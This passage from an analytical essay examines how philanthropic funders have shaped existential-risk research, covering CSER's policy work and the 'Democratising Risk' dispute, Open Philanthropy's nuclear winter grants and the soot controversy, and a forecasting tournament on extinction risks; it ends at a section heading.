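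Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan probably moved a little further. In 2021 CLR's fund supported his group's empirical game-theoretic analysis, which uses simulations to study games too complicated to solve directly. From 2024 the foundation gave him and Mithun Chakraborty $347,424 to develop standard measures of how cooperative new AI agents are, including agents built on language models. Wellman could apply familiar methods to a question the foundation badly needed answered. But language models were by then a popular subject throughout computer science, so he might have turned to them without the foundation's money.

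## Cambridge's risk centre and the dispute over "Democratising Risk"

Funders can affect which opinions researchers publish as well as which topics they choose. A public dispute about this began in December 2021, when a researcher from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and another from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) criticised their field's founding ideas. They said senior colleagues had tried to stop them, largely for fear of losing donors.

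### A centre that advises governments

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. Its researchers study threats such as AI, engineered diseases, climate change and food supply failures. Like FHI, it is an embedded institute that depends on private money. In its fundraising appeal, *Support us*, the centre says that none of its work would be possible without donors. Tallinn is himself a large donor to the field, and Elon Musk sat on the centre's advisory board in 2021.

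*Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, explains how CSER tries to influence governments while remaining an academic centre. They surveyed nine of the centre's experts, interviewed six and held a focus group with 26. They list about 50 organisations that CSER had worked with, including the Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization, OpenAI and DeepMind. Roughly four in ten were governments, parliaments or political parties, and nearly two in ten came from industry.

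One of their examples concerns the Biological Weapons Convention. CSER's researchers looked for a weakness in the treaty talks and asked a specialist what the talks could realistically achieve. They then held a workshop for the people involved, wrote up the results in different versions for different readers, and submitted a report to the UN. The report could also become the basis of an academic article, so the researchers did not have to choose between writing for the UN and writing for academics.

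British universities have their own reason to welcome this kind of work, because the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of their research, rewards effects outside academia. In its submission for 2021, CSER said its "research and lobbying activity" had helped to create a parliamentary group on future generations, inspire a campaign for a new law and change international norms on publishing AI research. This is CSER's own account, and Rios Rojas and colleagues admit that such effects are sometimes hard to trace or claim credit for. Still, the assessment let CSER describe its mission in terms that its university already cared about.

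Individual researchers gain less than CSER does from advising governments. Applications for jobs and fellowships usually have a section for peer-reviewed papers but none for advice to governments. A young researcher who spends three months helping a parliamentary inquiry may therefore have a weaker next application, even if the work improves CSER's next assessment.

Policy work can also narrow what researchers recommend. Rios Rojas and colleagues suggest asking policymakers what research they need, framing proposals "in a palatable way" and reassuring politicians that the proposals won't lose them votes. This is sensible advice for getting a minister to listen, but a researcher who follows it for years may stop proposing anything ministers would hate, such as a halt to a profitable technology. Funders may add to this pressure because they increasingly want to see practical impact.

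### The techno-utopian approach

The two critics were Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that one set of ideas, which they named the "techno-utopian approach", had dominated the study of existential risk from the start. It combines three views:

- Transhumanists see value in people becoming, or giving rise to, beings with abilities far beyond human ones.
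- Total utilitarians think that people should maximise the total amount of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live.
- Strong longtermists think that, in some situations at least, people should choose whatever they expect to be best for the distant future.

Cremer and Kemp found much of this in the field's most widely read books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They did not claim that every author accepts all three views, and they credited the approach with drawing attention to human extinction.

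Together, the three views can make the future outweigh almost everything else. "Democratising Risk" cites a low estimate that 10^16 people could still be born if humanity never leaves Earth. Bostrom's estimates, which include simulated minds, go as high as 10^58. Even at the low estimate, an action that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives on average, ten times as many as a project certain to save a million people today. The comparison depends heavily on whether a life that never begins counts as a loss in the same way as a death, and philosophers disagree about that.

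Cremer and Kemp mainly objected that researchers had built such views into their definitions. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. By this definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expected many people to find this strange, and added that people who value freedom or equality might not mind a future without industry. An online critic replied that such a future would have terrible child mortality, which is a reason, unrelated to simulated minds, to want technology.

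Ord's definition is more neutral. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and suggests that people first make the world safe and then take their time deciding what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp answered that people can't tell whether their potential is safe before they know what it consists of. They conceded that almost everyone would want to avoid certain outcomes, including extinction. Their objection is therefore much stronger for stagnation or the collapse of civilisation than for an asteroid that kills everyone.

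The choice of definition can change a risk estimate even when researchers agree on all the facts. Suppose two researchers both estimate a 2% chance of extinction this century and a separate 6% chance that survivors of a disaster will permanently live without agriculture. If one thinks such a life would destroy humanity's potential and the other does not, the first will report an existential risk of 8% and the second 2%. A minister who saw only the totals might think they disagreed about the danger. Cremer and Kemp noted a similar confusion among journalists, who repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

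Cremer and Kemp also thought that values affected the field's advice. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk, but *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than a delay or a halt. Cremer and Kemp noticed that researchers in the same field were often more willing to restrict dangerous biology. They suspected that this was because AI is central to the techno-utopian future and experiments on viruses are not. A ban may also be easier to enforce in biology, though they had not seen a convincing argument for this.

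Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the approach is unusual was rather thin. They cited a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were male. Neither survey measured what the public thinks about the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp called for better ones. They also accepted that an unpopular view may be correct, but thought it was risky for a field that claims to speak for humanity to rely on only one such view.

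### Proposals for a more plural field

Cremer and Kemp wanted to separate four subjects that the existing definitions run together. The questions below are illustrations:

| Subject | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | Would extinction be bad for any reason besides the deaths it involved? |
| Existential ethics | Would a fair society without advanced technology waste humanity's potential? |
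| Catastrophic risks | How likely is a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity? |
| Extinction risks | Could such a pandemic eventually lead to everyone's death? |

Scientists could work on the last two without settling the first two. Cremer and Kemp recognised that the separation can't be complete, because people need values to decide whether a precaution is worth the dangers it creates.

In a later version, published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term "response risk" for the danger that the field's recommendations will do more harm than good. To reduce it, they want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, learn from disaster research and climate science, bring in people with other approaches, and give the public a say over policies. One commenter objected that they had not discussed how a democracy could take account of future generations, who can't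 vote. This is a serious gap, because longtermists worry that living voters will neglect those people.

The most disputed example was Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom supposes that technological progress will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, and argues that intense surveillance and policing might then be one of the few ways to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp wrote that he "argues for the need for" such surveillance. Commenters objected that he was unsure whether the hypothesis was true and had discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer replied that Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had urged influential readers of the magazine *Aeon* to consider such measures. The paper's sentence does misdescribe a conditional argument, although a footnote mentions the other reading. But Cremer is right that officials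 may remember the proposal without its condition.

### The authors' account of the reception

Cremer (2021) described the paper's history in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on an online forum for effective altruism (EA). She and Kemp had written 28 versions and received comments from about 20 or more reviewers, roughly half of them chosen because they were expected to be sceptical. Many reviewers argued politely and improved the paper. Others, she wrote, accused the pair of bad intentions. Some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication and told them in private that criticising the movement's central figures might cost the field its grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors.

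The paper and the public replies to it are on record, but the private conversations are known only from the authors' account. The authors didn't name the scholars, to protect their privacy, and published no messages from them. One commenter asked what trying to "prevent" publication had meant in practice. The word could cover anything from well-meant advice to a threat.

The authors' account is still believable, partly because they admitted things that weakened their case. Cremer wrote that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. In the discussion that followed, one of the authors said that the scholars had given no convincing reasons for these fears, and that personal experience of Open Philanthropy's staff suggested they were unfounded. The author was more worried that people who controlled junior researchers' jobs had believed in the threat and acted on it.

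Funders quickly denied that they would punish such criticism. William MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help find money for in-depth criticism of effective altruism or longtermism. Another grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. A third person was glad the authors had published and wrote that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also wanted to fund critiques.

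A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy found it inconceivable that the funder would abandon FHI over one paper. He also noted that CSER did not appear in Open Philanthropy's list of grants, so there was no funding to cut. But an institute that hopes for its first grant also has a reason to avoid offending the funder.

These promises offer some assurance, since anyone who breaks a public promise risks embarrassment. But they don't prove much about later decisions, because a funder can turn down an application for many reasons and rarely has to say which.

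Colleagues also criticised the paper itself. A commenter called Rubi thought it covered too much and often asserted claims without arguing for them. Rubi particularly wanted it to address the case for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to list open questions, much like a research agenda, and that nobody expected the field's better-known papers to address every objection. She said Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's founding executive director, had made similar criticisms of a draft and repeatedly called it polemical. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that he was on leave, had not read the final version and imagined it was much better than the draft.

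Cremer claimed that reviewers' identification with effective altruism predicted their hostility better than anything else did. That could be a sign of group loyalty. But there were only about 20 reviewers, and those closest to the movement could also have been hostile because they knew the arguments that the paper left out. A later commenter learned that Émile P. Torres, who had publicly attacked longtermists, was originally a co-author, and suggested that reviewers who knew this may have expected an attack before they began to read.

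A fairer test would give each reviewer one of two equally well-argued papers with opposite conclusions about the techno-utopian approach. If the movement's supporters found many more faults in the critical paper and outsiders did not, Cremer's complaint about unequal standards would be much stronger.

### Self-censorship without instructions

Fear of losing money can suppress criticism in a field even if its funders want to hear it. Suppose an institute's director thinks each funder has a 5% chance of withdrawing its money after a critical paper. With a single funder, the institute has a 5% chance of losing its whole budget. With ten equal funders who decide independently, the average loss is still 5% of the budget, but the chance of losing everything is about one in ten trillion. The institute can survive the loss of a grant or two, so the same fear discourages publication much less. However,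 if all ten funders trust the same adviser, they offer little more protection than one.

The fear can grow as it passes from person to person. A director responsible for 20 salaries has good reason to be more cautious than a funder would want. The director advises a senior researcher to soften a paper, and the senior researcher tells a doctoral student to choose another subject. The student may conclude that the funder forbids criticism, although nobody has asked the funder. If the student then writes nothing, the funder has no chance to prove the student wrong by responding well.

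Published papers alone can't show whether this is happening. If 30 researchers in a field of 100 had serious doubts about the main approach, but only 10% of them dared to publish those doubts, there would be three public critics. There would also be three if only six researchers had doubts and half of them published. A reader who sees three critics therefore can't tell widespread fear from honest agreement.

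An anonymous survey could help, especially if researchers expressed far more doubt in it than under their own names. Comparing tenured researchers with those whose next contract depends on one donor would also help, though people who already disagree with that donor may be more likely to look for other jobs. Following the same people as their funding changes would be better still. If researchers became more critical soon after they gained an independent income, and similar colleagues did not, fear would be a likely explanation. Funders could record how often known critics apply and succeed, compared with other applicants of similar quality.

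Some people are afraid to criticise effective altruism openly. Several effective altruists thanked Cremer and Kemp privately and asked them not to mention their names. One commenter stayed anonymous for fear of never getting a job or a grant from the movement's organisations, and a long critique published anonymously in January 2023 gave similar reasons. The existing evidence doesn't show how common this fear is, because people who have it are the most likely to contact a critic. David Thorstad, however, criticised longtermism under his own name while working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

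Funders can't solve the problem by promising money to every critic. Some commenters thought that a funder should eventually drop researchers who keep making bad arguments, particularly if the arguments could do harm. Others replied that grantmakers struggle to judge the quality of research they disagree with. Both sides have a point, and having more independent funders would make each mistake less damaging. But one commenter warned that funders with very different views may end up paying for work that the others consider harmful.

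### How a community forms its beliefs

Funders can influence even honest agreement if they pay for the groups and events through which people come to agree. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied this process in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday*. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Shazeda Ahmed trained in information studies at Berkeley and, according to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, investigates who gets to define what AI is and what it is for.

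Ahmed and her co-authors analysed online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, AI safety research and prize competitions. They argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. As an example, they imagined a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student uses the same forums to read papers on making those models safer. The student's friends, career advice and technical reading all come from the same community, so the student may rarely hear anyone challenge an assumption its members share.

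This is a plausible account of how beliefs spread, and it doesn't require anyone to hide their doubts. But the study is descriptive and can't measure how much the community changed anyone's mind. The imagined student was worried about the ethics of technology before joining the club, and might have reached the same views by reading alone. To separate selection from persuasion, researchers could survey students before they join and a year later, and compare them with students who applied but couldn't join because the club was full.

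Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth, including the "AI ethics" researchers who focus on present harms. Those researchers have their own conferences, funders and favourite books. Without a comparison, readers can't judge whether AI safety is unusually closed or much like other young fields.

One event in the study could serve as a rough test of the influence of money. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaker backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, strengthened many of the community's organisations, media and projects, then dissolved when his company went bankrupt. The community was "still going strong" afterwards, which suggests its members did not hold their beliefs only to get his grants. But it is weak evidence about dependence on donors in general, since Open Philanthropy and others were still funding the community.

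The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power, so the issue's other papers are probably critical too. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf wrote in the issue's introduction that a small group of industrialists appears to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science (reported in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If they are right, a safety researcher who moves to an ordinary computer science department may exchange one set of powerful funders for another.

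### After the dispute

"Democratising Risk" became a chapter in an academic book in 2024, and other chapters of the book discuss democracy in research and policy on existential risk. FHI's closure that April seems to have had little to do with the paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who posts online as Sean_o_h, now directs a Cambridge programme on AI and also works with CSER. He has argued that effective altruists should get to know more fair-minded outsiders, because the best defence against unfair attacks will come from them.

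Cremer's demands went well beyond the paper. She wanted effective altruists to break up large funding bodies, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical work and make grant decisions more openly. These proposals drew new attention after Bankman-Fried's company collapsed. When the podcast Critiques of EA (2023) interviewed her and Kemp, its hosts linked to a reply called "The EA community does not own its donors' money". A movement can't vote to divide a private foundation, so the owners would have to agree. They could divide it without giving up all control, for example by letting several independent panels each spend part of the budget.

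Funding for AI safety is becoming less dependent on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This gives critics more places to apply, if the newer funders decide independently. However, a former insider complained in *How democratic is effective altruism really* that the movement relied increasingly on large donors and still pushed back against dissent. To address this complaint, funders could publish how many critics they have supported since MacAskill made his offer, and whether those critics later won grants for other work.

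## Philanthropic funding of nuclear winter research

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling of the Earth's surface that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University in New Jersey, and Owen Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, had studied it on and off for more than 30 years by 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Winter with Alan Robock and Brian Toon* (2016). The researchers at Oxford and Cambridge worked at institutes that depended on donors, but Robock and Toon were already established professors when Open Philanthropy gave them a large grant in 2017.

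### From burning cities to famine

The flash from a nuclear explosion over a city can ignite things kilometres away, and the blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. The Hiroshima bomb burned about 13 square kilometres. If there is enough fuel, small fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a powerful column of hot air carries smoke upwards. Part of that smoke is soot, black particles of carbon that absorb sunlight.

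The effect on the climate depends largely on how high the soot rises. Rain removes most of it fairly quickly from the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 17 km of the atmosphere. No rain falls in the stratosphere above, so soot that gets there can spread around the world and stay for years. Sunlight also heats the soot and the air around it, which lifts the soot even higher.

Soot in the stratosphere reduces the sunlight that reaches the ground, so the land cools, less rain falls and harvests shrink. The soot also destroys ozone, which lets more ultraviolet radiation through.

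Open Philanthropy's *Conversations with Professor Alan Robock, July 27 and 29, 2016* (2016) records Robock's description of his team's early results to the funder. A war between India and Pakistan might put 5 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere. Global temperatures would then stay below those of the Little Ice Age, a cold period that ended in the 19th century, for over a decade. Food production in the United States and China would drop by 20–40% for five years. If the United States and Russia used all their weapons, they would create about 150 million tonnes of smoke, and summer temperatures would fall below freezing.

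### The first wave of research

Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested in 1982 that a nuclear war would start huge forest fires and darken the sky. The next year Brian Toon, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued that burning cities would produce even more soot, and called the resulting cooling nuclear winter. Soviet scientists also found severe cooling when they ran the first three-dimensional climate model of such a war.

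Foundations helped to publicise the theory of nuclear winter. The Rockefeller Family Fund and the Kendall Foundation supported a conference in Washington in the autumn of 1983, where Sagan and others presented their results to the press some weeks before their main paper appeared in *Science*. The scientists had already done the calculations, so the foundations had more influence on how many people heard about the results than on the results themselves.

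The publicity also made it easier to dismiss the scientists as campaigners. Edward Teller, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not directly deny that the Earth would cool, but argued that there were too many uncertainties for anyone to know (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*).

American and international agencies paid for larger studies, which softened the most extreme forecasts but still pointed to catastrophic cooling. In 1986 two other scientists described a milder "nuclear autumn", using a simulation that covered only a few weeks and had no ocean. They still expected large effects on the climate, but Robock and Toon complain that people in policy circles used their work to claim that nuclear winter had been disproved.

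Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War. In 2007 Robock, Toon and colleagues studied it again with a model that included the ocean and could simulate a decade. They found that even a war between India and Pakistan, using far less than 1% of the world's nuclear arsenal, could cool the climate more than anything in recorded history.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Robock could get public money for other research. In 2016 he had recently received a three-year grant from the National Science Foundation to study solar geoengineering, or reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. He told Open Philanthropy that nuclear winter research was more important to fund because he knew of no money for it. The funder's neglectedness criterion favoured such projects.

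In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Rutgers $2,982,206 over three years for work by both professors, mainly to pay graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In April 2020 it added $3 million over another three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)* (2020), which kept the funding at about $1 million a year.

Robock and Toon (2017), in *Environmental and Human Impacts of Nuclear War*, their proposal for the first grant, explained what they wanted to improve at each step:

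| Step | Earlier research | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| War | Two scenarios | About five, chosen with nuclear experts |
| Fires | Old surveys and simple estimates of fuel | Surveys of modern buildings and simulations of city fires |
| Soot | Particles that never change | Particles that clump together, gain coatings and react |
| Climate | Three models of the smallest soot scenario | More scenarios, which other teams could repeat |
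| Food production | Two crops in the United States and three in China | Major crops worldwide, and fisheries |
| Food supply | Rough estimates of famine | Models of trade, prices, hoarding and migration |

Open Philanthropy's own description, in *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling* (2017), follows these steps almost exactly, so the professors had largely chosen the questions. One small difference is that Open Philanthropy wanted to know how the climate would respond to the soot, "if at all", whereas Robock and Toon had written that the basic physics of blocking sunlight was "not in doubt".

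Open Philanthropy hoped to learn how likely nuclear winter was and what it would be like. A low estimate would also have been useful, because the funder could then have spent more on other risks.

### Research for disarmament

Robock wanted the results to create enough fear of nuclear war to convince countries to give up their weapons, according to the funder's notes from 2016. In 2017 he published an open letter to Donald Trump about nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, according to Wikipedia's *Alan Robock*. He also contributed to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize.

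Robock and Toon were equally open about this in their proposal, written shortly before United Nations talks on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. They said their earlier results had already informed the movement behind the talks. They wanted governments and the public to have much more specific information, so that the nuclear powers would face pressure to disarm faster.

They also hoped to influence military planners. One of their planned scenarios was an American first strike on Russia with no retaliation. If the smoke from Russian cities ruined American harvests, the United States would suffer terribly from a war it had apparently won. Robock and Toon had called this "self-assured destruction".

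A scientist who wants nuclear weapons abolished has a reason to prefer frightening results, but also a reason to avoid claims that his opponents can easily refute. Robock warned the funder that publicising his rough early results could invite "justified criticism" of crude models, and he wanted better models first. Because he is open about his aims, readers can check the assumptions those aims are most likely to affect.

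The Future of Life Institute shared more of his public aims. In 2022 it gave Robock and seven others an award for reducing the risk of nuclear war by developing and popularising nuclear winter research. It also funded universities directly. Toon's project at Colorado, described in the institute's *Studies of Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Conflicts*, includes finishing a list of military targets in NATO countries, Russia and Russia's allies, and estimating deaths from the explosions themselves. It also includes communicating the results to the public. The project summary already describes smoke as the greatest danger to the world's population in a nuclear war, so this grant extended the theory more than it tested it.

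### The estimates of famine

The best-known result of the Open Philanthropy grants came out in *Nature Food* in 2022. Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues considered five amounts of soot from wars between India and Pakistan, ranging from 5 to 47 million tonnes, and 150 million tonnes from a war between the United States and Russia. They used a climate model to estimate the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, then used crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would still produce.

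"Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection" (2022) estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. After a smaller war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot, about 250 million people would lack enough food by the end of the second year.

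These figures assume that food is divided so that as many people as possible get just enough to survive. Suppose a country of 100 million people has enough food to give each of them 1,200 calories a day, but a person needs 1,900 to survive. If everyone got an equal share, everyone would eventually starve. Under the researchers' assumption, 63 million people would live and 37 million would die.

The estimates also assume that international trade in food stops. Without trade, countries that import most of their food would fare very badly, while a large exporter like Australia could have plenty left over. Governments might well ban exports in such a crisis, but even limited trade would save many people. Robock and Toon had proposed to study a range of responses, from free trade with famine relief to complete hoarding, and the headline figures are close to the pessimistic end of that range.

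Xia and her colleagues considered some adaptation. People could eat part of the grain that now feeds animals, or waste less food, but in the worst cases this would not help much. They did not assume that farmers would move to warmer regions or switch to hardier crops. But they also left out some things that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser and damage from ultraviolet radiation. The death tolls are therefore better understood as results of these assumptions than as forecasts.

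Open Philanthropy also paid for a little work on making these deaths less likely. It gave Penn State University $109,063 to plan research on producing food from unusual sources when there is little sunlight (Open Philanthropy).

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Xia and colleagues started their simulations with the soot already high in the atmosphere, but the main scientific dispute is whether it would rise that high.

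The amount of cooling depends heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, as a rough calculation shows. A hundred fires the size of Hiroshima's would burn 1,300 square kilometres. If each square metre held 250 kg of fuel, and 2% of that weight became soot, the fires would produce 6.5 million tonnes of soot. If 80% of it reached the stratosphere, that would be about 5 million tonnes, enough for the cooling that Robock described. If only 5% did, it would be about 0.3 million tonnes. The fuel and soot figures are only illustrations, but the two camps disagree in roughly this way about how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

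In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the same war between India and Pakistan. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot high in their climate model's atmosphere, they found effects similar to those in Robock's earlier work. But their simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather soon removes it. They therefore predicted a much smaller effect on the climate.

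Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had simulated the wrong kind of fire. The team had based its target on a suburban part of Atlanta, which has far less to burn per square metre than the centre of a crowded Indian or Pakistani city. Fuel matters in their argument because more of it produces both more soot and more heat to lift the soot. The Los Alamos team defended its conclusion in a published response.

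Scientists at Livermore reached a more mixed conclusion in 2020, finding that the outcome depended heavily on how densely the fuel was packed. With enough fuel, smoke from the same war could dim sunlight for about four years, a serious effect but a shorter one than Robock's team had predicted.

Forest fires offer some evidence that a large fire can lift smoke into the stratosphere. Robock and Toon pointed to the 2001 Chisholm fire in Canada, which put about as much smoke there as they would expect from one Hiroshima-sized firestorm. It is harder to say how often a bombed city would burn in the same way, since concrete rubble may smother the fuel beneath it and nobody has measured a firestorm in a modern city.

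Ross, a doctoral candidate in history, argues that this disagreement divides scientists by employer. University researchers have mostly predicted severe cooling, and scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. The laboratories benefit from spending on nuclear weapons, which is harder to justify if a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it. He also complains that the laboratories do not work with the university scientists, who learn about the laboratories' research from conferences and publications.

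His evidence about motives is fairly thin. It includes a remark by one Los Alamos scientist, Manvendra Dubey, who told a committee that researchers should be "very even handed" because the subject affected national security. The Livermore result only partly fits the pattern. Neither Robock's hopes for disarmament nor Los Alamos's interest in weapons shows how high smoke would rise. It would be fairer to compare the teams by having both predict how high the smoke rose from several real fires before they saw the measurements.

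### The National Academies' report

The US Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published it in June 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for it. The review committee heard from people on both sides, including Robock, Toon, Reisner and Dubey.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) does not say how likely nuclear winter is. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect particular wars to particular outcomes. It accepted that intense fires can send material into the upper troposphere and lower stratosphere, but found it hard to predict when this would happen, because scientists know too little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how fires spread through rubble and how much soot those fires give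 off.

Some of its criticisms apply to the most alarming scenarios. Many earlier studies assumed much larger wars than today's stockpiles allow, and some assumed that countries would use every weapon they had, whereas the committee thought about half was more likely. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and wanted researchers to include targets outside cities. Speakers at the launch encouraged scientists to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes" (Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*).

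The amount of soot can depend as much on the choice of targets as on the number of weapons. Using half the weapons would not necessarily halve the soot, because if the attackers hit the largest cities first, the later bombs would fall on places with less to burn. If they aimed mostly at missile silos in open country, there might be far less soot.

The committee's main recommendation was that several teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. This could show whether teams disagree because of the fires they assume or because of how their models handle smoke. But the models could all agree and still be wrong if they relied on the same poor data about fuel.

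A United Nations panel is also due to report in 2027. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), it is the UN's first scientific panel dedicated to the effects of nuclear war. Ross reports that China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for the study, and that the United States abstained.

### What the money changed

Open Philanthropy chose to fund a question the professors were already studying, and did little to change it. They had been working on it since the 1980s and had published their main claim about India and Pakistan ten years before the first grant.

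The grants drew other specialists to the subject. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, Yunping Xi, an expert on building materials, and his students would estimate what could burn in modern cities. Julie Lundquist, who studies weather in cities, would simulate the fires with her students. Joshua Coupe, a graduate student at Rutgers, would work on the climate models. Most of these people could use the same skills elsewhere, for example on wildfires that spread into towns, so the funding may have changed their research topic but not their careers.

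The grants made the clearest difference to the scale of the research. Before 2017, the team had studied a few crops in two countries after one small hypothetical war. Five years later, it could estimate famine in nearly every country under six war scenarios. Robock might have managed part of this without the grants, but he had been struggling to find any funding for it.

It is harder to tell whether the funding affected the findings. In 2016 Robock told Open Philanthropy that existing models implied 1–2 billion deaths from famine in a nuclear winter, and the highest estimate in 2022 was over 5 billion. Better models and a clearer definition of the war may explain the increase. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy asked for a high estimate, and it allowed in its description of the grant that the climate might not respond at all. But a funder can still bias a debate by paying one side to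 write many more papers than the other.

A funder that wants an accurate estimate should also pay people to look for mistakes in it. Carl Shulman, who has advised Open Philanthropy, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had supported funding for nuclear winter research and especially valued critical work that would show if the research was wrong. He worried that people would otherwise dismiss the results as advocacy. However, both Rutgers grants supported the same two professors, and the description of the first mentions no parallel project by sceptics.

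Los Alamos already had government money and some of the world's best computers, so it had little need for charitable funding. A better candidate would have been a neutral university team that knew how to model large fires. A tenth of the $6 million would have paid for a postdoctoral researcher there to spend several years on the one step the two camps disagreed on.

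## Forecasting tournaments that bring together experts who disagree about risk

Open Philanthropy paid one side of the nuclear winter dispute to improve its estimates. It also paid people who disagreed about the danger of AI to question each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict the future, ran the AI project. Its leading researchers also hold posts elsewhere, Philip Tetlock as a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and Ezra Karger, the research director, as an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

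Tetlock is best known for studying superforecasters, people who have repeatedly predicted political and economic events better than others, mostly less than two years ahead. In 2022 the institute asked both superforecasters and specialists about dangers over the rest of the century. The specialists knew more about the dangers but had no record of accurate forecasting.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

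The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The specialists included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who studied existential risk at think tanks. Participants first made their own forecasts, then joined teams where they explained their reasoning, commented on each other's forecasts, and could change their answers. The 172 questions covered subjects from carbon capture to human extinction.

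Forecasting tournaments normally reward accurate forecasts, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes. The institute therefore paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. If the superforecasters' median answer to a question is 1%, someone who guessed that it would be 2% does better than someone who guessed 10%, even though the true risk is unknown.

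The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for all causes combined, and the institute published separate figures for AI and nuclear war. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
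| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but their disagreement about nuclear war was proportionally similar. The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement may have been about how fragile humanity is in general.

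The tournament did not produce good shared predictions. It was supposed to do so by combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, as the blogger Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also felt no connection to his team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because he doubted that such complex subjects could be discussed properly in comment threads. Also, 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the tournament lost many of the people who were supposed to make the case for concern.

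The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is only weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because their accuracy might reflect good judgement, but people with typical opinions also find it easier to guess what everyone else thinks.

### The first answers

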